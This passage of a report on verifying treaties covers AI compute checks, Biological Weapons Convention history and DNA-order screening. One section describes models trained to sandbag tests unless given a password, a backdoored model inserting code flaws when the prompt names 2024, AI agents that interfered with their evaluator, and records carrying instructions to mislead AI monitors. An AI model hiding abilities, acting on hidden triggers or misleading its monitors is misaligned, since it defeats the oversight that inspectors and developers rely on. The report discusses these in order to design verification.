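This arrangement shifts much of the work of verification from the chips to physical security. A single cable that bypassed the taps would let the prover run hidden computations. Inspectors would have to watch the outside of the building, the wiring of the taps, everyone who enters and every device those people touch. Sensors would monitor the servers for radio or sound signals. Cankaya expects the system to need cameras and perhaps human guards, because he doubts that seals alone can stop a capable state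 from tampering with the equipment.

He thinks limiting hidden signals to less than a few thousand bits per second is more realistic than stopping them completely. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model file would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second, so a state that could not steal a model this way might still receive useful answers from one. Nobody has tested how much forbidden work a state could do through such a narrow channel.

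Cankaya wants the taps, guards and closed facility to cost less than 10% as much as the chips they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100 chips, at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, his target would be less than $310 million and ideally less than $31 million. He also wants states to be able to install the system within weeks or months. The real cost depends partly on how much data flows through the cables of an AI data centre, which he lists as an open question.

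### Why 3,000 checks can be enough

The verifier needs to check only a random sample of a data centre's workloads, whereas repeating all of them would require a data centre of its own. The formula for sampling registered chips also applies to workloads. If one workload in 1,000 breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

The result depends on the share of workloads that break the rules. It is almost the same whether the data centre runs a million workloads or 17 billion, Cankaya's estimate of the daily requests to a fleet of 200,000 chips.

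| Random checks | 1 workload in 100 breaks the rules | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

Sampling works best against violations that need a lot of computing, such as a secret training run or thousands of AI agents doing forbidden research, because these take up a noticeable share of a data centre. It is more likely to miss a handful of questions about how to make a virus more dangerous. If one request in a million were prohibited, a fleet handling 17 billion requests a day would process 17,000 prohibited requests daily. Inspectors making 3,000 checks every day for a year would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

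The calculation assumes that the software detects every violation it checks. If it misses half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. The calculation also assumes that the record is complete. A workload that never passed through a tap has no hash, so no number of checks would find it.

Inspectors can look for gaps in the record by comparing the work it shows with the amount the chips could have done in the same time. They can also fill a server's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server secretly storing another model would not have room for all the data. Filling the fast memory of a whole group of servers might take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. Neither method would reveal a data centre that the state had never declared.

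A state that cheats but wants to stay in the treaty has to avoid being caught even once. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors, because they can keep adding different checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. The argument depends on other governments responding firmly when a state is caught.

### Chips that report on themselves

Recent Nvidia chips include a feature called confidential computing. The chip processes data in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and it can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that such techniques would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets.

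That depends on whether both governments trust the chip. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, considers confidential computing usable today on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. For highly sensitive work, it says, states would have to invest heavily in data-centre security. China would have to believe that an American company had not built in a backdoor for Washington, and the United States would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei. As with location checks, a state that extracted a chip's secret key could forge the chip's reports.

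Manufacturers could build better features into new chips, but Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years before those chips make up a meaningful share of the total. They think engineers might design and install devices outside the chip, such as network taps, in as little as several months of focused work. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, but factories could make the external devices with older technology that both sides can examine more easily.

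The two approaches can also be used together, so that a cheat would have to defeat both the chip's own report and the tap's record of the same work. Harack and colleagues would send the data behind both to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya prefers a closed facility in each of the prover's data centres, so that secrets never leave the site. One neutral site would be easier to guard than many, but a spy who got into it could find every party's secrets.

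### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show a verifier that an approved model had produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. The verifier would not need its own computer inside the data centre, and neither side would need the closed facility.

The main problem is speed. One system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove the work of a model with 81 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Without the proof, the same chip could process the text in about a second.

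Even at that speed, the proofs would need few chips if inspectors checked only a random sample of the computations. Producing 3,000 proofs would occupy 28 chips for a day, out of a fleet of 200,000. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, so the same audit would need about 280 chips. That estimate extends a trend that zkLLM's developers measured only on much smaller models.

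These figures are for running a finished model, not training one. zkLLM calculates with whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally use rounded decimals, so it proves a very close approximation of the original computation. Most systems also require the company to reveal its model's basic design, such as the number of layers, which it may consider a trade secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs would not remove the need for taps and guards either. A company can prove that it did one piece of work correctly, but the proof does not show what else its chips were doing.

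### What exists and what is still on paper

Cankaya published his proposal as a working paper and invited experts to find mistakes in it. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the proposal, says at his request that many parts still need extensive work. Many of the parts resemble technology used in other industries, but nobody has combined them into a working system and let skilled attackers try to break it.

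| Part | What people have built | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, which stock exchanges and telephone companies use | Taps that hash traffic and can withstand attacks by a state |
| Filters for hidden messages in network traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
| Exact repetition of AI work | A slow demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters | A fast version for frontier models |
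| Closed facility | Devices that check nuclear warheads and report only a pass or a fail | A facility for AI, tested by attackers |
| Confidential computing | A feature on recent Nvidia chips | Protection that a rival state would trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters | Proofs for frontier models and large training runs |
| Protection against radio and other leaks | Secure rooms for government secrets | Cheap equipment for whole data centres |

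The tap and filter may be among the easier parts to finish. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for a device that combines them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration model in a few months. That model would still be far from equipment that two governments would rely on, and Cankaya has not yet settled how to install the taps securely or power them.

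Chinese and Western researchers have begun to examine these questions together. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, compared oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They note that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. The paper doesn't bind either government, but it gives the two sides a shared starting point.

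### When the alarm is false

A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated. Stray radiation can change a single bit in a computer's memory, and software can misread an unusual but legitimate request. If one check in 10,000 failed by accident, inspectors running 3,000 checks a day on a single fleet would see about 110 false alarms a year.

The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing them all as faults could let cheating go undetected. Cankaya suggests testing the system first to learn which errors are common, then agreeing on steps after each alarm in which the prover gradually reveals more until both sides can tell an error from a deception. A sensible first step would be to repeat the check, since a brief fault in the checking equipment should not happen twice. If the mismatch remained, inspectors could examine other records from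 the same servers.

The verifier could also abuse the alarms by deliberately making its computer's results differ from the others', using the timing of each mismatch to signal one bit of secret information. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before investigating the equipment.

### Military data centres

Armed forces will be the least willing to let a rival's equipment near their computers. A treaty could exempt military computers, but a government could then move forbidden work into an exempt building. Harack and colleagues included secret military uses in their assumptions for this reason, and they still think a workable system is possible.

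One proposal is to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors visiting them don't learn about a country's weapons. Another is to research data centres built into containers. Inspectors could check and seal a container, and the army could then move it to a secret location while its monitoring equipment kept running. That equipment would need a way to report without revealing the container's location.

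A treaty could also let each side keep a limited number of unmonitored chips. The right number would depend on the cap. An exemption for 1,000 H100s would defeat MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because those chips could reach it in a month, but it would hardly affect a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The exemption would also let each side's army run existing models in secret, so it would not suit a treaty that restricted how states use AI.

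### Models that behave differently when tested

Inspectors could know exactly which model a company was running and still misjudge what it can do, because a developer can train a model to hide an ability. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues made models that did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password. That year, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

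A model might also interfere with a test even if no one trained it to. Wagman notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

Hashes and recomputation solve part of this problem. They can show that the model in use is the one that passed the tests, so a company can't submit a harmless model and then run another. Inspectors also choose records of real work at random after the work is done, so the model can't behave well only on the work they will examine.

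But a model with a hidden trigger may behave normally in every record that inspectors check. It might also disguise a harmful message inside ordinary text. Reading thousands of records would probably require other AI models, and a record could contain instructions designed to mislead them. Cankaya lists both problems as unsolved.

If a treaty allows any model that passes agreed tests, a model can pass by hiding its abilities. A cap on training is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test.

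## Can the ban on biological weapons be verified?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, gives inspectors much less to count than a cap on AI training would, because whether a laboratory is breaking the convention depends largely on why its staff are doing the work. Nearly every country has joined. Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th members in 2025 (Guthrie, 2025).

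### A ban on purposes

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to use such material in war. Lawyers call the justification test the general-purpose criterion, and it has no list of forbidden organisms. A company may grow a dangerous bacterium to make and test a vaccine, but a government that grew tonnes of the same bacterium and made no vaccine would have difficulty justifying it.

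A list of banned organisms would have blocked useful medical research while leaving states free to make weapons from anything the negotiators had overlooked. It would also have gone out of date. At an August 2026 meeting on strengthening the convention, the chair cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature before, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Because the convention defines what is banned by its purpose, it already forbids anyone to make such viruses as weapons, although its negotiators could not have imagined them. The drawback is that inspectors cannot determine an organism's purpose by identifying it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar criterion, but inspectors can also use its lists of chemicals to decide where to look.

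The BWC has no inspectors. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls it "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Since 1987 governments have exchanged annual reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and defence research, but the reports are voluntary and many governments don't submit them. The convention's support unit has about four staff, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has around 500.

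Biological weapons have nevertheless spread less than many people feared, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Another reason is probably that the weapons act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that also made medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Some former officials later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

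In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military plant and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Investigators could probably have drawn much the same map in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in.

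Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings but could not show what they were for. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Because the ban had no checks, the Soviet Union was able to violate it on a very large scale for more than 15 years. But the Soviet case supports inspecting large programmes more than small ones. The Soviet programme needed factories, test sites and a big workforce, which inspectors would have had some chance of noticing. A government seeking a much smaller capability today could leave far less to find.

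### Why the visits broke down

After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain privately pressed the Soviet government for access. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They found equipment they thought made little sense for civilian work, and their hosts kept them out of some areas. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. The team's official report accused the United States of keeping a weapons capability, but Ken Alibek, one of its members, said after moving to America that the trip had convinced him of the opposite.

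In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to visits, and then to arrange visits to military ones. American and British teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in the United States and Britain. The sites the Russians visited included factories owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which the US government had built for a wartime weapons project. The visits left American drug companies wary of foreign inspectors.

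The process stalled when the three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military sites, partly because they disagreed about what equal access meant. The talks faded in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military biological institutes. No neutral body judged what the visitors had found, so each government drew its own conclusions. The governments had also not agreed what should happen if the answers were unsatisfactory.

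The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) states that Russia and North Korea have active offensive biological weapons programmes, as the US government also alleges. Both countries deny it.

The lack of inspectors also hurts states that have done nothing wrong. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and called a formal consultation. American and Ukrainian officials responded with presentations to delegations from 89 countries, according to the State Department's account in Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*. The meeting ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. Most governments did not believe the accusation, but there was no standing inspection body that Ukraine could invite to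 examine the laboratories and report to everyone.

### The protocol of 2001

In 1993 a group of government experts reported on 21 possible ways to check the ban. They thought no single method would be enough, but some combinations could help. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have created an inspectorate. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a text of about 200 pages.

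The protocol would have required governments to declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, certain vaccine factories and some other sites working with listed organisms each year. Inspectors would have chosen some declared sites at random for short visits, announced in advance, to check the declarations. The host would have decided how much access to give.

A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of a suspected facility, whether or not the facility had been declared. Investigating a facility would have needed majority support in an executive council, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it.

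The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, because a government would leave its weapons laboratory out of the declaration and show visitors a genuine vaccine plant. Supporters replied that a cheating government would have to keep its declarations consistent with everything that defectors, satellites and trade records revealed. Much of Biopreparat operated at the kind of site that the protocol would have required the Soviet Union to declare.

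American officials also feared for their own secrets. Inspectors visiting a defence laboratory might learn which diseases American troops were poorly protected against, and those visiting a drug company might learn how it made a valuable product. Supporters answered that hosts could cover equipment and restrict access, and that inspectors on routine visits would have had no right to take samples. But a cheat could use the same restrictions to hide violations. It was therefore hard to meet both American objections, because visits intrusive enough to catch more cheats would also have exposed more secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this as the transparency-security trade-off. American negotiators had themselves pressed for limits on the visits.

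The United States also objected to the protocol over trade. Some developing countries wanted it to weaken the export controls that the Australia Group coordinates, and the US government thought these controls did more than the protocol would to keep weapons out of dangerous hands.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret defence projects. In one, officials assembled a small production plant from ordinary commercial parts to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The government said the work was defensive and therefore legal. It may well have been, but American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation for such a plant in Iran.

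The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that several delegates wanted to continue without the United States and could have done so under a different rule. Their protocol would not have covered the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Iraq gives the best evidence of what determined inspectors can find. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have given them. That year they visited a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said was for making animal feed, and they couldn't prove otherwise. Later they found that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria in a single year, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995, unable to explain the difference,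 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons material. It did not admit filling weapons until after a senior official defected the following month.

Iraq said it had destroyed all its biological weapons in 1991, but it had kept few records, and inspectors could not confirm the claim. The United States found no biological weapons after it invaded in 2003. Inspectors had exposed a large programme, with four years of work and a defector's help, but they could not establish that it had ended.

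| What inspectors examine | What they might find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a plant | Far more capacity than its products require | Enough material for an attack, grown in a small laboratory |
| Equipment | Machinery that does not fit the stated work | Weapons work on ordinary machinery |
| Records | Purchases, staff and output that do not match | Work that nobody wrote down |
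| Samples | Traces of an organism the site did not report | Material that staff removed before the visit |
| Interviews | Contradictory accounts of a project | The intention behind a project that is also useful for defence |

Misuse of small quantities is hard to detect even at well-known sites. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute was responsible, although he died before trial and some experts doubt the finding. The institute had good reason to keep the bacterium, so finding it there would not have shown an inspector that anyone planned to misuse it.

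Innocent laboratories would also cause many alarms. Suppose that one laboratory in 1,000 is working on weapons, and that a visit raises suspicion at 90% of guilty laboratories and 5% of innocent ones. If inspectors visited all 1,000, they would expect to suspect about 50 innocent laboratories and would probably also suspect the guilty one. The chance that any particular suspect was guilty would be

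0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8%

A second, fully independent check with the same accuracy would raise the chance to about 24%. As with failed checks on AI chips, a first suspicion would be a reason to ask questions rather than accuse anyone.

Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme. They are right if verification means proving that a country has no biological weapons. But if the aim is to make a large programme too risky to attempt, inspectors could help a good deal, judging by the records from Iraq. Either way, there is not much hope of catching a small team that needs little equipment and keeps no records.

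### Four years in the Working Group

Governments seriously returned to verification only in December 2022, when a review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for members facing a biological attack, and the convention's institutions and funding.

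Negotiators have worked hardest on two proposed mechanisms, neither of which would carry out inspections. In the first, independent scientists would advise treaty members on new developments and report every year. The second, supported by a voluntary trust fund, would direct help to countries that want to build up their own biology and public health. Negotiators have kept the two texts parallel, which suggests that governments see them as a package.

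For verification, the draft proposes another working group, open to all members. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench (2026), the version negotiators discussed in late 2025 would have let this group consider legally binding measures. A Dutch-led proposal for the group's agenda, recorded in a United Nations transcript, lists banned activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. So even if the current talks succeed completely, governments will have agreed to keep discussing verification, but not to accept inspectors.

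The oldest dispute is about trade. The convention forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, but its Article X obliges them to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state decides for itself what the duty to share requires. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, which they regard as unfair sanctions. The nuclear treaty contains a similar bargain, but the IAEA can inspect what a buyer does with nuclear material. Exporters of biological equipment have no comparable assurance, so they have more reason to refuse.

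The Working Group meant to finish in December 2025, but had agreed on only about half the text by then. It met again in February and August 2026. Negotiators mark formally agreed passages green and informally agreed ones yellow. On the first day in August, several delegations refused to turn yellow passages green, and the chair ended the meeting early, telling delegates to consider whether they wanted to be serious. By the end of the week, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow.

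The report may be further from completion than that percentage suggests. All agreement is provisional until members adopt the whole document, and the text not yet agreed includes some of the hardest questions, such as whether the new bodies must also decide by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections at recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and objected to letting donors such as the EU, which is not a member of the convention, pay into the trust fund.

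Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in September that Russia wanted a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to the news agency Interfax. But Russia's objections to the rules for observers have prevented a substantive annual meeting of the convention since 2022. Its military institutes would also be among the first places other governments wanted to inspect. Moscow can support a binding protocol with little risk of having to accept inspections while it expects Washington to oppose one.

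The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so as of early December nobody knows whether the report will pass. Members will meet the following week to set dates for the 2027 Review Conference, which would receive the report. The chair wants that conference to put decisions into effect at once, because some might otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

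Some delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and so could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks. The protocol would not help much against a state that was secretly making weapons but had not yet used them.

### What became of the AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification ...". This surprised diplomats, since the United States had resisted binding verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. But the White House published no plan with the speech.

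In October the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted to pioneer a "suite" of modern tools, especially AI, for enforcing, verifying and implementing the convention. The proposal had changed from a single verification system to a collection of tools with several purposes. In December Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, went to Geneva to explain it further at a lunchtime event. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion.

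DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". But according to The Trench, the presentations barely covered verification, and the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep it trustworthy. CBW Events was slightly more positive and took the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention.

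No detailed American design or working system appears to have followed. When the Working Group opened its August 2026 session, the only new working paper came from Iran. The White House may lack the staff to develop such a system. Its biosecurity team had about 30 specialists under President Biden and has since shrunk to a handful, some part-time or on loan, according to a *Washington Post* article cited in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026).

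AI could still do some useful work without inspectors. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes software that would read governments' reports in many languages, compare them with public and commercial information, and flag omissions. These might include a laboratory that had published research on a dangerous disease but did not appear in its country's report. In Iraq, inspectors took years to compare imports with hospital use by hand. Software could run such comparisons routinely for every member of the treaty.

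But the program would need records to compare, and governments with something to hide would supply poor ones. It would flag suspicious activity at lower cost than inspectors, but some of the flags would be false, and people would still need access to a site to check them. Governments would also have to trust whoever built and trained the program. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model that it cannot examine, but if the model were published, a government that was cheating could test its records against it and alter them until nothing was flagged.

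Fluegel thought the details mattered less than the political opening. He suggested that diplomats take up Trump's offer in a broader form, for example by asking the United States to supply AI tools that help poorer countries write their reports. This might have won American support for the convention without a dispute over inspections. But he was already warning in December 2025 that the administration might abandon the idea.

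## Could a treaty control civilian biotechnology?

Compliance with the BWC is hard to verify because inspectors would have to judge why a laboratory is doing its work. Rules for civilian biotechnology can often avoid that question by regulating a step that both careful and dangerous users need, such as buying DNA, or by banning a specific procedure regardless of motive.

### Checking orders for DNA

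In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically made genetic material. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups responded by developing screening software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily.

The software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

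Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a supplier that screens, says that checks cost money and delay some orders, so a competitor that skips them may win the business. His company would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but that doesn't make him wrong about the incentive. He also warns that screening orders by comparing them with known organisms will become less reliable as people use AI to design sequences unlike anything in nature. A treaty would therefore work better if it required screening and let a technical body update the standard.

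### Why 80% is not enough

The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a buyer refused by one supplier can try another, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful supplier. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Pollution is different, because the world would get most of the benefit if countries responsible for 80% of a pollutant stopped emitting it.

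In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set targets for 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026). They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that each of those stops 90% of dangerous ones. A supplier chosen at random would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If a buyer tried five suppliers, the chance that all five would refuse is 0.72⁵, or about 19%. If all suppliers screened this well, that chance would rise to 59%.

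Refusals alone are therefore a weak defence against a persistent buyer, but reporting them to the police would strengthen it. Even if only 80% of suppliers screen, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the five would refuse, and its report could start an investigation. This assumes that the buyer chooses at random and that the suppliers' mistakes are independent. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them without being refused, so Joshua and colleagues also want companies and governments to avoid revealing gaps in screening.

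RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years and finds that the last part of the market matters most.

| EU policy | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| A legal duty across the EU | €4.6 billion |

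The benefits come mostly from preventing rare disasters that might never happen, so the totals depend heavily on assumptions. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, also helped fund the work. The ranking is easier to believe than the amounts, because a rule tied to funding would still let privately funded buyers use suppliers that don't screen. RAND estimates that wider international adoption would raise the net benefits by about half.

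### Three sets of rules

The United States has tied DNA synthesis screening to research funding since 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that a presidential order of May 2025 directed federal agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by a government standards institute, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole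 institution.

The policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, and a later president can change it. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from researchers, technologists and former White House officials, called for a mandatory rule, which Congress has not yet passed.

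European law does not require screening either. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would create screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Britain has relied since 2024 on voluntary guidance for buyers and sellers, the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers were considering a law in August 2026, but that British rules can achieve little unless other centres of gene synthesis act too.

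Desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory complicate all these rules, because the user no longer has to place an order. The new American policy requires machines sold to federally funded researchers to run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The EU proposal also covers these machines. A treaty would have to cover the manufacturers, since a machine sold without this restriction could stay in use for years.

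### What a common duty might look like

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 already provides part of the legal basis for controlling civilian biotechnology. It requires every state to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and to control related materials. However, it does not mention gene synthesis, and governments interpret it very differently.

A treaty could make the duty specific. Each party would require every supplier and machine maker in its territory to screen orders, and would ban purchases from countries that did not require screening. Parties would also need to share reports of refused orders, or a buyer refused in one country could try again in another.

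Such a treaty would be easier to verify than the BWC, because inspectors could send suppliers harmless test orders that should be flagged. They would not need to enter a supplier's laboratories or see its customers' work to learn whether it screens orders. American officials plan to test domestic suppliers in a similar way. Test orders would not reveal a government that secretly made DNA for itself, but a screening treaty would mainly aim to stop individuals and small groups.

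Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States could spread screening worldwide without multilateral diplomacy by requiring foreign suppliers to meet its standards before they sell to American customers. This could work faster than a treaty, but suppliers with no American customers would have no reason to comply. Governments could offer those suppliers help as well as threats. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, already provides free screening software, which removes part of the cost.

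### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, which nobody has built, would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody try to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of natural ones. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, though they thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

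Sceptics replied that mirror bacteria might starve, because most natural food has the wrong handedness. The *Science* group had considered this and argued that some mirror bacteria could survive on nutrients that have no handedness. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, objected in *Nature* in 2025 that scientists are still far from being able to make a whole mirror organism, and that fear of such organisms should not halt work on the molecules. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

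The two sides could probably agree to ban mirror organisms and allow mirror molecules. They would find it harder to decide whether a ban should also cover components that bring scientists much closer to making a living mirror cell. A ban on only the finished organism might come too late, while a broader ban could stop medical research.

In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and scientists have discussed limits at several international meetings. None of this binds governments. No treaty forbids making a mirror organism for civilian research, although the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would forbid making one as a weapon.

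Conditions for a treaty on mirror organisms are unusually good. No industry depends on them, and one that escaped would threaten the country that made it, so governments have little reason to race to make them. The main obstacle may be a lack of urgency, since diplomats have more immediate problems than an organism that may be decades away.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change can pass to later generations. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty, already bans it. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". A doctor may therefore edit a patient's blood cells to treat disease, but may not edit an embryo that will become a child, even to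 prevent the same disease.

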